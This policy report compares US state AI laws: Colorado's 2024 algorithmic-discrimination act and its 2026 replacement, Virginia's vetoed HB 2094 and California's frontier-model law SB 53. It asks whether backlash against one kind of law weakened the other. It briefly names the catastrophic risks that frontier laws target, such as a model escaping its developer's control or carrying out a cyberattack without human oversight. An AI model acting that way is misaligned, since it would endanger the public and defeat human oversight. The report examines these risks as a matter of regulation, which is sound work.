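# Backlash against algorithmic-discrimination laws and its effect on other AI regulation

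## Two kinds of AI law and the claim that one harms the other

Since 2024, state legislators in the United States have tried to regulate artificial intelligence through two very different kinds of bill, discrimination bills and frontier bills. Discrimination bills apply to companies that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. They would require those companies to check that the software does not disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or a similar trait. Frontier bills apply to the few laboratories that build the most capable AI models. They address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

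Colorado enacted an algorithmic-discrimination law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025 out of concern that it would dampen innovation, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Legislators were debating frontier bills in the same years, also under the heading of "AI regulation", so anger at the discrimination bills may also have sunk or weakened the frontier bills. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what each kind of law requires people to do.

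### An employer with a ranking tool

Suppose a Denver retailer with 400 employees buys a program that scores job applications, and a manager interviews only the top twenty applicants. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) never took effect, but its text is a good example of how a discrimination law handles such a case.

Hiring is a "consequential decision" under the statute, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to, or the terms of, employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or essential government services. Software that makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in making it, is a "high-risk" AI system. The retailer's tool is high-risk even though a human chooses whom to hire, because its scores can change who gets an interview.

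The vendor is the "developer" and the retailer is the "deployer". Each must use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people on the basis of a protected trait. The vendor must give the retailer documents describing the kinds of data used to train the tool, its known limitations and how it was tested for discrimination. If the vendor finds that the tool has probably discriminated, the vendor has ninety days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knows of.

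The retailer has more paperwork. It needs a risk-management program and an impact assessment. The assessment is a written review of the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, the steps taken against that risk, and the plan for monitoring the tool in use. The retailer must repeat it every year and within ninety days of a substantial modification. It must tell applicants beforehand that the tool will play a part. A rejected applicant gets the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

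Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. A company that has met the documentation and notice duties can use its compliance in its defense, because compliance creates a rebuttable presumption that the company used reasonable care.

Nearly anyone doing business in the state who uses such a tool must comply. The Colorado General Assembly partially exempted deployers with fewer than fifty employees. If they meet certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data, they can skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public website statement. They must still use reasonable care and give applicants the notices and the chance to appeal. The law plausibly covers thousands of ordinary businesses, most of which have never built any software.

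### Disparate impact in numbers

The word "impact" in Colorado's definition is important because it extends the definition beyond intentional discrimination, which is called disparate treatment. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately burdens a protected group, whatever the employer intended. A ranking tool can produce disparate impact even without data on applicants' sex, for instance by rewarding an unbroken work history.

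The best-known check is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on hiring tests. It appears in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law. Enforcers generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

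*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives a simple example. A firm has 100 male and 100 female applicants and hires 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The women's selection rate is about 0.67 of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold, so the firm fails the test. It would have needed to hire 24 women to pass. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has the same ratio, but if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men.

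The ratio measures the size of a gap but doesn't account for how easily chance could produce it. Even at the larger firm, if men and women had equal chances, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same rates, a gap that wide would almost never occur by chance.

For this reason, courts treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. Raghavan and Kim stress that a ratio below it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Statistics are also only the first step in a lawsuit. Once the plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well.

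So an employer cannot determine its legal position from a single number, and Colorado's legislators did not supply one. A supporter would call that flexible, but a firm of sixty people would probably think it needs to hire a lawyer.

Disparate impact is also the subject of a federal dispute that has little to do with AI. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers toward racial discrimination. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rescinding the guidelines would not end the liability, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, according to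 the Daily Report article. An employer generally remains the target of such claims even when it bought the tool from somebody else.

Someone who thinks disparate-impact liability is wrong in principle has a reason to oppose Colorado's law, but that reason does not apply to a frontier bill about weapons and models that escape human control. Some of the backlash was therefore against this kind of liability rather than against AI regulation in general.

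### A laboratory with a powerful model

A laboratory might train a model so good at finding software flaws that it could mount a serious cyberattack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the frontier counterpart to Colorado's statute. Its effective date is January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law also defines the risk narrowly, as a single incident in which the model materially contributes, in one of a few listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

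That list includes a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but not one that merely coaches a human hacker, because the clause on "expert-level assistance" applies only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The laboratory must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the laboratory decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, whether it brings in outside assessors, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from its own internal use. For each new model, the laboratory must also publish a report summarizing the risk assessments. It must send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and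 must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. The legislature did not set a level of safety that models must meet. Each developer writes its own rules under required headings, and the state can punish it for breaking them.

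Very few companies have to do any of this. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three models above the threshold as of May 2026, from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. The count relies on outside estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The true number of companies may be higher, because the statute also covers those that have only begun training such a model, but it is still a handful. CSIS also found that frontier bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts have much the same core as SB 53.

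### How a fight over one could hurt the other

The spillover claim is that the fight over discrimination bills caused some frontier bills to fail, pass later, or pass in a weaker form than they otherwise would have. Showing that both kinds of bill met resistance in the same years does not establish that cause. The fight could have affected frontier bills in several ways, and each needs different evidence.

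The simplest explanation of how one kind of law could harm the other is that legislators watch Colorado struggle, conclude that AI regulation in general hurts innovation, and apply that conclusion to the next AI bill, whatever is in it. Brookings describes something close to this, saying that the vetoes of Virginia's bill and a California bill showed how hard broad AI laws are to pass and led other states toward narrower ones. But the California bill was SB 1047, a frontier bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, before Virginia's veto. On that evidence, the fight over frontier regulation could just as well have influenced the discrimination bills.

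Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could harm frontier laws even if nobody changed their mind about them. Congress might respond to Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law with a ban broad enough to cover California's frontier law, SB 53. In 2025 a House committee proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The proposal defined AI partly by outputs such as "a score, classification, or recommendation", which nearly describes the retailer's ranking tool. As Brookings describes it, the ban also covered state rules on AI design, performance, civil liability and documentation, and documentation is most of what a frontier law requires. Congress dropped that proposal, but the White House still wants a national law that overrides state ones. Under its own terms, SB 53 would give way to any such law.

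A court ruling on an algorithmic-discrimination law could also harm frontier laws. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law on April 27, 2026. A pending suit by xAI could delay the replacement too, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The effect on frontier laws depends on the court's reasoning. A judgment about discrimination duties would not affect SB 53, but a judgment that a state may not compel AI developers to publish statements about their products' risks would threaten both kinds of law, since Colorado's 2024 statute and SB 53 each required such statements.

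The last route is through legislators, who may ask for less in their bills when they expect a fight. This effect is the hardest to detect because the evidence is often a clause that nobody wrote. In the case of SB 53, some of the narrowing was recorded. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill's authors had dropped mandatory independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". But this is little evidence of what caused the narrowing, and the same governor's veto of SB 1047 a year earlier is a much more direct explanation than anything in Colorado.

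Algorithmic-discrimination laws might also help frontier safety laws pass. A law that makes a few rich laboratories publish their safety plans looks modest compared with one that binds every sizable employer in a state, and its sponsors can present it as the reasonable option. The California Legislature included a finding in SB 53 about the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". CSIS found that the most burdensome frontier proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law.

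But frontier bills have not always had this advantage. In August 2024, New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California's and Colorado's AI Legislation* judged the frontier bill SB 1047 a greater threat to innovation than Colorado's law, especially for developers who release their models openly. Whether a frontier bill looks modest depends on what is in it. It may also look modest because it was narrowed, in which case the same backlash could have won it some votes and also led legislators to cut some of its provisions.

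### Four questions for the frontier cases

Each frontier bill since 2024 offers a chance to check the claim, and four questions do most of the work.

1. Did opponents cite the discrimination laws? A governor or lobbyist who names Colorado while attacking a frontier bill is the most direct evidence available. It is not conclusive, since people reach for handy examples to defend positions they already hold.

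2. Were they the same people and groups? A landlord or a hospital has no stake in SB 53. The big AI developers might have a stake in both kinds of law, and xAI plainly does, as a challenger of Colorado's law and a developer above the frontier threshold. The industry does not act as a bloc, though. On SB 53, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the AI developer Anthropic praised the bill, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected, and OpenAI and Meta found good points in it without endorsing it.

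3. Did the text or the outcome change? Loud opposition that alters nothing is not spillover in any sense that matters. Successive drafts, votes and veto messages are the places to look, and a change counts for more when someone recorded the reason for it.

4. Would the opposition have arisen anyway? SB 1047 is the awkward case for the spillover claim. It drew heavy industry resistance and a veto when Colorado's law was four months old and more than a year from its planned start. In the passage of the veto message that CSIS quotes, Newsom objected that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", which is a complaint about frontier regulation on its own terms. Frontier bills could plainly attract powerful enemies without any help from Colorado, so evidence of spillover has to show something over and above that.

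## Colorado: a law delayed, then replaced before it took effect

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before any company had to obey it. The original law's lead sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator, also sponsored the replacement. When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 bill, he attached a letter asking for changes. The backlash was therefore partly a disagreement among the people who had made the law, and it began before anyone had tried to comply.

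### What companies would have had to do

The law's central duty was reasonable care, and most of the required paperwork was a way to prove it. The Colorado General Assembly also included a defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations. The Denver retailer, for example, could defeat the attorney general's case if it found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review and fixed it. The retailer would also need to have otherwise followed a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

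Frameworks of this kind also set the standard for the retailer's risk program. The program had to name the people and processes that would find and reduce the risk of discrimination, and the retailer had to keep revising it for as long as it used the tool. The requirements depended on the size of the company, the kind of system and the sensitivity of the data. A sixty-person firm did not need the same program as a national bank, but neither company could look up its exact requirements.

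A deployer could reduce the work of the impact assessment by hiring someone else to write it, covering several comparable tools in one document, or reusing an assessment written for another law. But the retailer also had to check separately each year that its tool was not causing discrimination, and the statute gave no method for doing so. A firm with ten applicants of each sex could do this check in good faith and learn almost nothing, for the same reasons that the four-fifths rule is unreliable in small samples.

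Some notice duties went well beyond hiring. Any company that offered consumers an AI system to interact with had to tell them it was AI, unless that was obvious. The retailer had to tell a rejected applicant how far the tool had contributed to the decision, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. This notice had to be in plain language, in every language the retailer normally used with customers, and in a format that people with disabilities could use.

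A retailer that discovered its tool had discriminated also had to report this to the attorney general within ninety days. The attorney general could demand the retailer's risk policy and impact assessments, but the public could not get them through an open-records request. These rules gave companies a reason not to look hard for discrimination, because they had to report what they found to the only official who could sue them. The defense for self-discovered violations weakened that incentive, but a cautious lawyer might still have told a client to look no harder than the statute required.

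Start-ups also objected that the partial exemption for companies with fewer than fifty employees covered only deployers. A three-person company selling a résumé screener would have had to provide the same documents, public statement and ninety-day reports as a multinational. The law was more lenient toward some industries that already had a regulator. It treated insurers as fully compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing rules on insurance algorithms, and banks if their examiners applied guidance at least as strict as the law.

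### A signature with reservations

The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. About six House Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no. The trade group Consumer Technology Association and some technology companies then urged Polis to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

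Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". In a letter to the legislature, he acknowledged the importance of preventing discrimination but worried that the bill could stifle innovation in a young industry. He told industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, and he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, according to Forman, Glasser and Shah in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. He also objected that the bill regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, which is the older dispute over disparate impact applied to software. He wanted a federal rule instead of separate state ones.

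The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also warned early on that Colorado's law would lead to a patchwork of state rules. The general argument is that differing state rules burden companies so much that one national rule, or none, would be better. It has some force for hiring tools, since an employer with shops in five states would rather not run five compliance programs. But the argument doesn't depend on what the rules are about, so an opponent can use it just as easily against a state law on AI and biological weapons. Of the early complaints about SB 24-205, this one could most easily carry over to a frontier bill.

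The letter's timing also counts against the simplest version of the spillover claim, because Polis was worried about innovation before there was any struggle in Colorado for other legislators to watch.

### Impact assessments and general-purpose models

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, argues that impact assessments fit narrow scoring tools but not general-purpose models.

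The retailer's ranking tool is the easy case for an impact assessment. It has one purpose, takes the same kind of input every time and produces a score. The vendor can list its intended uses, and the retailer can count how many men and women the tool ranks in the top twenty. Most of the assessment's headings have an obvious answer.

Suppose instead that the manager has no ranking tool, pastes thirty résumés into a chatbot and asks which ten people to interview. SB 24-205 excluded chatbots from the high-risk category if their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content. But the exclusion ended once a chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and any AI-generated recommendation used as a basis for such a decision counted as a substantial factor. The retailer would therefore probably have become the deployer of a high-risk system, possibly without anyone at head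 office knowing.

It is unclear what the retailer should then write. The same chatbot also drafts emails and plans shifts, so its "purpose" depends on what each employee asks it to do. Its answers can change with the wording of the request, so the retailer can learn little about one manager's prompt by testing another's. The chatbot's developer would have nearly as much difficulty, because it would have to describe the foreseeable uses of a product that people use for almost anything.

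A defender of the law can answer much of this from the statute itself. The assessment was about a deployment, so the retailer had to describe how it used the chatbot to pick interviewees and could ignore the emails. It had to include only what it reasonably knew or could find out. And if an employer can find out almost nothing about how a system ranks people, it has a reason not to use the system to rank them. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the 2026 law's sponsors appeal to a similar principle, arguing that people who lose a job or a home because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes.

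This reply works for an employer that has decided to use a chatbot for hiring, though less well for the manager with thirty résumés. The statute was written for companies that deliberately deploy a system and can then do the paperwork, but employees often start using a general-purpose model before their company has decided to deploy it.

Ball's objection is weak against frontier bills, even though they cover general-purpose models. Under SB 53, a developer assesses its own model for a short list of catastrophic capabilities, which it can test for without knowing how every customer will use the model.

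### Two years of attempted repairs

Industry groups took up Polis's invitation to fine-tune the law. BSA, a trade group for software companies, marked up the statute line by line in a December 2024 version that the Colorado General Assembly has on file. Rodriguez tried to amend the law in spring 2025 with SB 25-318, but the bill failed. In August 2025, legislators passed SB 25B-004 in a special session, which moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and left the law's duties in place.

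A delay is easier to agree on than an amendment because it doesn't resolve the dispute. Companies that wanted the law repealed and groups that wanted it enforced could both hope to use the extra months to get their way.

A task force convened by the governor then spent six months on a new framework, and the 2026 bill would enact many of its recommendations, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Boudjalis writes in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* that the group's draft replaced most of the prescribed internal procedures with notices, plain-language explanations, human review and recordkeeping. Companies would therefore have to explain their decisions to the people affected, but would no longer have to show that they had looked for discrimination beforehand.

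The legislature then moved quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of SB 26-189, shows that the bill was introduced in the Senate on May 1, 2026, four days after a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the old law. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 on May 7, and the House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, again by 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

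The task force had already done its work when the court order came, so the order had little influence on the bill's contents, though it may have helped the bill advance. Federal pressure is harder to rule out as an influence because both xAI's lawsuit and an executive order against state AI laws targeted Colorado.

SB 26-189 passed by much wider margins than the 2024 law did. The vote is strong evidence that few legislators still wanted the 2024 law, but weaker evidence that they wanted the new one. Voting no in effect meant keeping the 2024 law, which was due to take effect in seven weeks. Even a legislator who disliked all AI regulation therefore had a good reason to vote yes, because SB 26-189 was the lighter of the two laws.

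### What the 2026 law changed

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output used to help make decisions about people. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

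| Subject | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Work, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services, essential government services | The same areas without legal services | Mostly kept |
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty | Dropped |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Deployers, with an exemption for some small ones | No such duty | Dropped |
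| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No such duty | Dropped |
| Public summary of tools and their risks | Developers and most deployers | No such duty | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for customers | Uses, training data, limitations, tests for discrimination | Uses, training data, limitations, instructions for use and human review | Kept, without the tests |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough | Kept, but lighter |
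| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the tool's role, types and sources of data | The decision and the tool's role within 30 days; details of the tool and data on request | Kept, but changed |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request, where commercially reasonable | Kept, with a stricter definition |
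| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that caught it themselves | Usually 60 days' warning before a lawsuit, until 2030 | Added |
| Fault in discrimination lawsuits | No rule | Developers and deployers answer according to their share of fault | Added |

Some lawyers and commentators read this as a retreat and others as a refinement. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" and notes that it omits the most controversial parts of the old one, including the duty of care and the impact assessments. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues instead that the new law shifts attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

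That is a strange description of the change. The 2024 law was mainly about preventing discrimination, and on that the 2026 law is a retreat. It doesn't define algorithmic discrimination, and none of its remaining duties would reveal a disparate impact. Suppose the retailer's tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, and more women than men have such gaps. A rejected woman can find out that the tool scored her and correct a wrong date on her résumé, but her own file won't show that women fail more often than men, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure this.

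The act's changes to human review are a better example of refinement. The 2024 law provided for human review but did not specify what a reviewer had to do. Under the 2026 law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output.

The provisions on fault may matter more. Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the 2026 act confirms that a developer as well as a deployer can be liable under them if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended. A developer generally can't use its contract to make the deployer pay for the developer's share of the fault. For an applicant who can prove discrimination, this could be more useful than an impact assessment in the deployer's files. But she still has to prove it, and the deployer no longer has to produce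 the documents that would have helped her.

The 2026 law also moves partway toward Ball's position on general-purpose models, though not necessarily because of him. It excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize, translate or draft, as well as chatbots that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions and whose terms of use forbid that use. The chatbot exclusion should protect developers in most cases. It may not protect the manager with thirty résumés, because it applies only if no "person" intended the chatbot for such a decision, and the manager arguably did.

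The change had mixed effects on small businesses. The new duties apply to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. But the new law drops, for everyone, the duties from which the old law exempted small deployers. A ten-person firm mainly gains a recordkeeping duty and loses the duty of care, so it is probably better off.

In the same month, Colorado legislators passed a separate law on chatbots, HB 26-1263, which requires operators to estimate users' ages and to have procedures for users at risk of suicide. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, reports that AI and information technology remained "a strong legislative priority" in 2026. Any general turn against AI regulation caused by the fight over SB 24-205 should have been strongest in Colorado, but legislators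 there regulated chatbots even as they weakened the discrimination law.

### The fight moves to the rules

The 2026 law requires Attorney General Phil Weiser to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on what companies disclose after an adverse decision and how people exercise their rights. He may also clarify what "materially influence" means. His draft rules also cover the chatbot law (Colorado Attorney General, 2026).

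Business groups began asking for narrower rules in July. CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, warned that the law's ambiguities "could chill AI innovation in Colorado". It noted that California's rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a much higher threshold. The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, made a similar complaint. AFSA (2026) called the requirements "substantially broader" than comparable ones elsewhere and said they partly duplicated federal law.

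Trade groups continued to make the innovation argument after Colorado repealed the duties that had first provoked it. A comment letter is limited evidence, since trade groups tend to ask for less regulation whatever the starting point. But it suggests that legislatures can't expect to end this objection by removing the most burdensome provisions, which might be useful for sponsors of frontier AI bills to know.

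Consumer groups, by contrast, asked Weiser to use the rules to close loopholes in the statute. The request came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay (EPIC, 2026).

Weiser published a first draft on August 11. It extended obligations to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back (2026), and set detailed standards for human review. The draft also offered the public two competing tests for when a tool falls under the law, and the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The timetable on the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page set a September 23 deadline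 for a revised draft, which came out on October 6, less than three months before the law's start date.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections to the revised draft, including one to a presumption about when a tool influenced a decision. Under the draft, a tool's output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it was about the person in question, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. If the retailer's tool ranks an applicant 150th, the manager sees the ranking and the applicant gets no interview, the law is presumed to apply. The retailer can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant.

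Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful manager may reach the same conclusion as the software without relying on it. That is true, and the statute requires the output to affect the outcome. But the applicant cannot know what the manager relied on, while the retailer can keep a record of it, so there is good reason to make the retailer produce the evidence. The legislature also expressly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions in defining material influence.

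The Chamber's case is weaker on human review because Crenshaw understates the statute's requirements in arguing that the draft goes too far. Crenshaw says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but it also requires, among other things, that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not defer automatically to the software.

The Chamber also wants companies to disclose categories of data sources instead of naming each data broker, school or former employer, and to be able to withhold an applicant's score. Crenshaw says scores can reveal how a proprietary model works and might help fraudsters. But the score is probably the most informative part of the file for the applicant, even if she has no right to correct it.

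At the public hearing on October 26, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw is right that this statement is not binding. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

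This part of the debate has produced very little evidence about costs. The Chamber complains that Weiser's office has published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses, and asks for one. For the state's own costs, the act appropriates $46,190 to the Department of Law, assuming the work would take an additional two-fifths of one full-time position. That is a modest budget for supervising every employer, landlord and lender in Colorado that uses such software, and it suggests that legislators expected few enforcement cases, at least in the first year.

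Weiser's office had not announced final rules by early December 2026. Davis Polk treats the law's start as conditional on the rules being finished, but the act sets an effective date of January 1, 2027, with no such condition. If the rules are late, companies may have to comply with the statute before they know how the attorney general interprets it.

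## Virginia: the 2025 veto of a narrower bill

In February 2025, Virginia's legislature passed the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act (HB 2094), which was narrower than the Colorado law that critics said covered too much. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democratic delegate, sponsored the bill, which was due to take effect in July 2026. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025.

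### When a decision counted as AI-driven

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) kept the framework of Colorado's 2024 law, including the duty of care, the risk program and the impact assessments, but applied those duties to far fewer decisions.

Colorado's 2024 law would have covered the retailer's ranking tool. Virginia's bill would have covered it only if the tool's output was the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that the company decided without human involvement or without "meaningful consideration by a human". The tool also had to be "specifically intended" for such decisions.

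Suppose the retailer were in Richmond. If the manager read every application and treated the ranking as one input, the bill would not have applied. If she read only the top twenty, the tool would seem to be the principal basis for rejecting the applicant ranked 150th, because nobody looked at his application. But the vendor could argue that ranking is a "preparatory task", which the bill excluded.

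It is unclear whether the bill covered hiring. It listed access to employment among consequential decisions, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, reads this as excluding employees. Applicants were presumably still covered, though a defense lawyer would surely have argued otherwise.

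Virginia's HB 2094 excluded chatbots that answer questions and make recommendations if their terms of use banned discriminatory or unlawful content. Unlike Colorado's exclusion, this one still applied when the chatbot influenced a hiring decision. The manager who pastes thirty résumés into such a chatbot would therefore have created little legal risk for her employer, and Dean Ball's objection about general-purpose models had much less force against the Virginia bill.

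The bill was narrower in other ways too:

- It covered the provision or denial of a loan or an apartment, but not the price or terms. A lender whose software charged one group more would have had no duties under it.
- A rejected person got reasons, corrections and an appeal only if the decision used personal data beyond what that person had supplied. An applicant scored on his résumé alone would have got none of these.
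- Deployers had to assess a system before first using it and before a significant update, instead of every year. Nobody had to report discrimination to the attorney general.
- Many health-care uses were exempt, as were insurers already subject to state supervision.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Penalties were at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for a willful one, plus legal fees. The attorney general could give a company 45 days to fix a problem before suing.

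HB 2094 was broader than Colorado's law in a few ways. It also covered decisions about parole and marital status. The parole clause would have applied mainly to software vendors, because the bill did not treat government bodies as deployers. More importantly, the bill did not exempt small businesses, as Davis Polk (2025) noted.

### The votes and the lobbying

The Senate passed the bill 21 to 19 on February 19, and the House agreed to the Senate's version 52 to 46 the next day, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), which draws on the legislature's records. The votes split almost entirely along party lines, according to the roll calls on FastDemocracy's page for the bill, *High-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). In the Senate, every Democrat voted yes and every Republican voted no. In the House, all 46 no votes came from Republicans, and the yes votes came from 51 Democrats and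 one Republican, Baxter Ennis, who had voted no two weeks earlier.

Plural Policy's *Vote on HB 2094* (2025) records two Republican senators voting for the bill in committee on February 12. Both voted against it a week later.

Most of the organized opposition came from national groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto the bill on the day the Senate voted, and the R Street Institute (2025) did the same a day later. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, compared the bill to European Union rules. ALEC Action (2025), the lobbying arm of a network of conservative state legislators, called it similar to legislation "enacted in Colorado and rejected in Connecticut".

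Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology coalition, used Colorado more directly. In Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, urged Virginia to learn from Colorado, where the governor had voiced doubts about the law and lawmakers were already considering rolling it back. Within a year, Colorado's troubles had become part of the case against the next discrimination bill. This is good evidence that the argument spread between states, but only from one discrimination bill to another. National groups lobby on many kinds of technology bills, so they could probably use the argument against a frontier bill more easily than a Virginia landlord could.

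The bill's supporters included the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a Senate committee they supported the amended bill. So narrowing the bill may have won over some businesses.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still had objections after the Senate rewrote the bill. In January, before the rewrite, the Chamber sent a letter warning about small businesses and a patchwork of state laws, and in February it repeated the warning about small businesses. Consumer advocates thought the bill was too weak. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argues that the bill's loopholes would have made it "almost meaningless in practice", and the group welcomed the veto.

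### Youngkin's reasons

The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025) is less than a page long, and its objections vary in quality. Youngkin argued that the bill would burden small firms, reduce jobs and investment, and impose rigid rules, and that existing laws protected consumers.

The bill's text best supports his complaint about small firms. It lacked Colorado's partial exemption for them, so a ten-person company that let software reject applicants unseen would have needed the full risk program and impact assessment, while a bank could count as compliant because it already had a regulator. Some provisions would have helped small companies, such as one letting them cover several similar tools in a single assessment. The bill also would not have applied to many small companies, because someone at a small firm usually reads the applications.

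Exempting small firms would have dealt with much of this objection. Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments (Andrews, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, 2025), and he proposed amendments to 160 other bills that session (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes*, 2025). His decision to veto this one instead suggests that he had concerns beyond small firms, or that he did not want a law of this kind at all.

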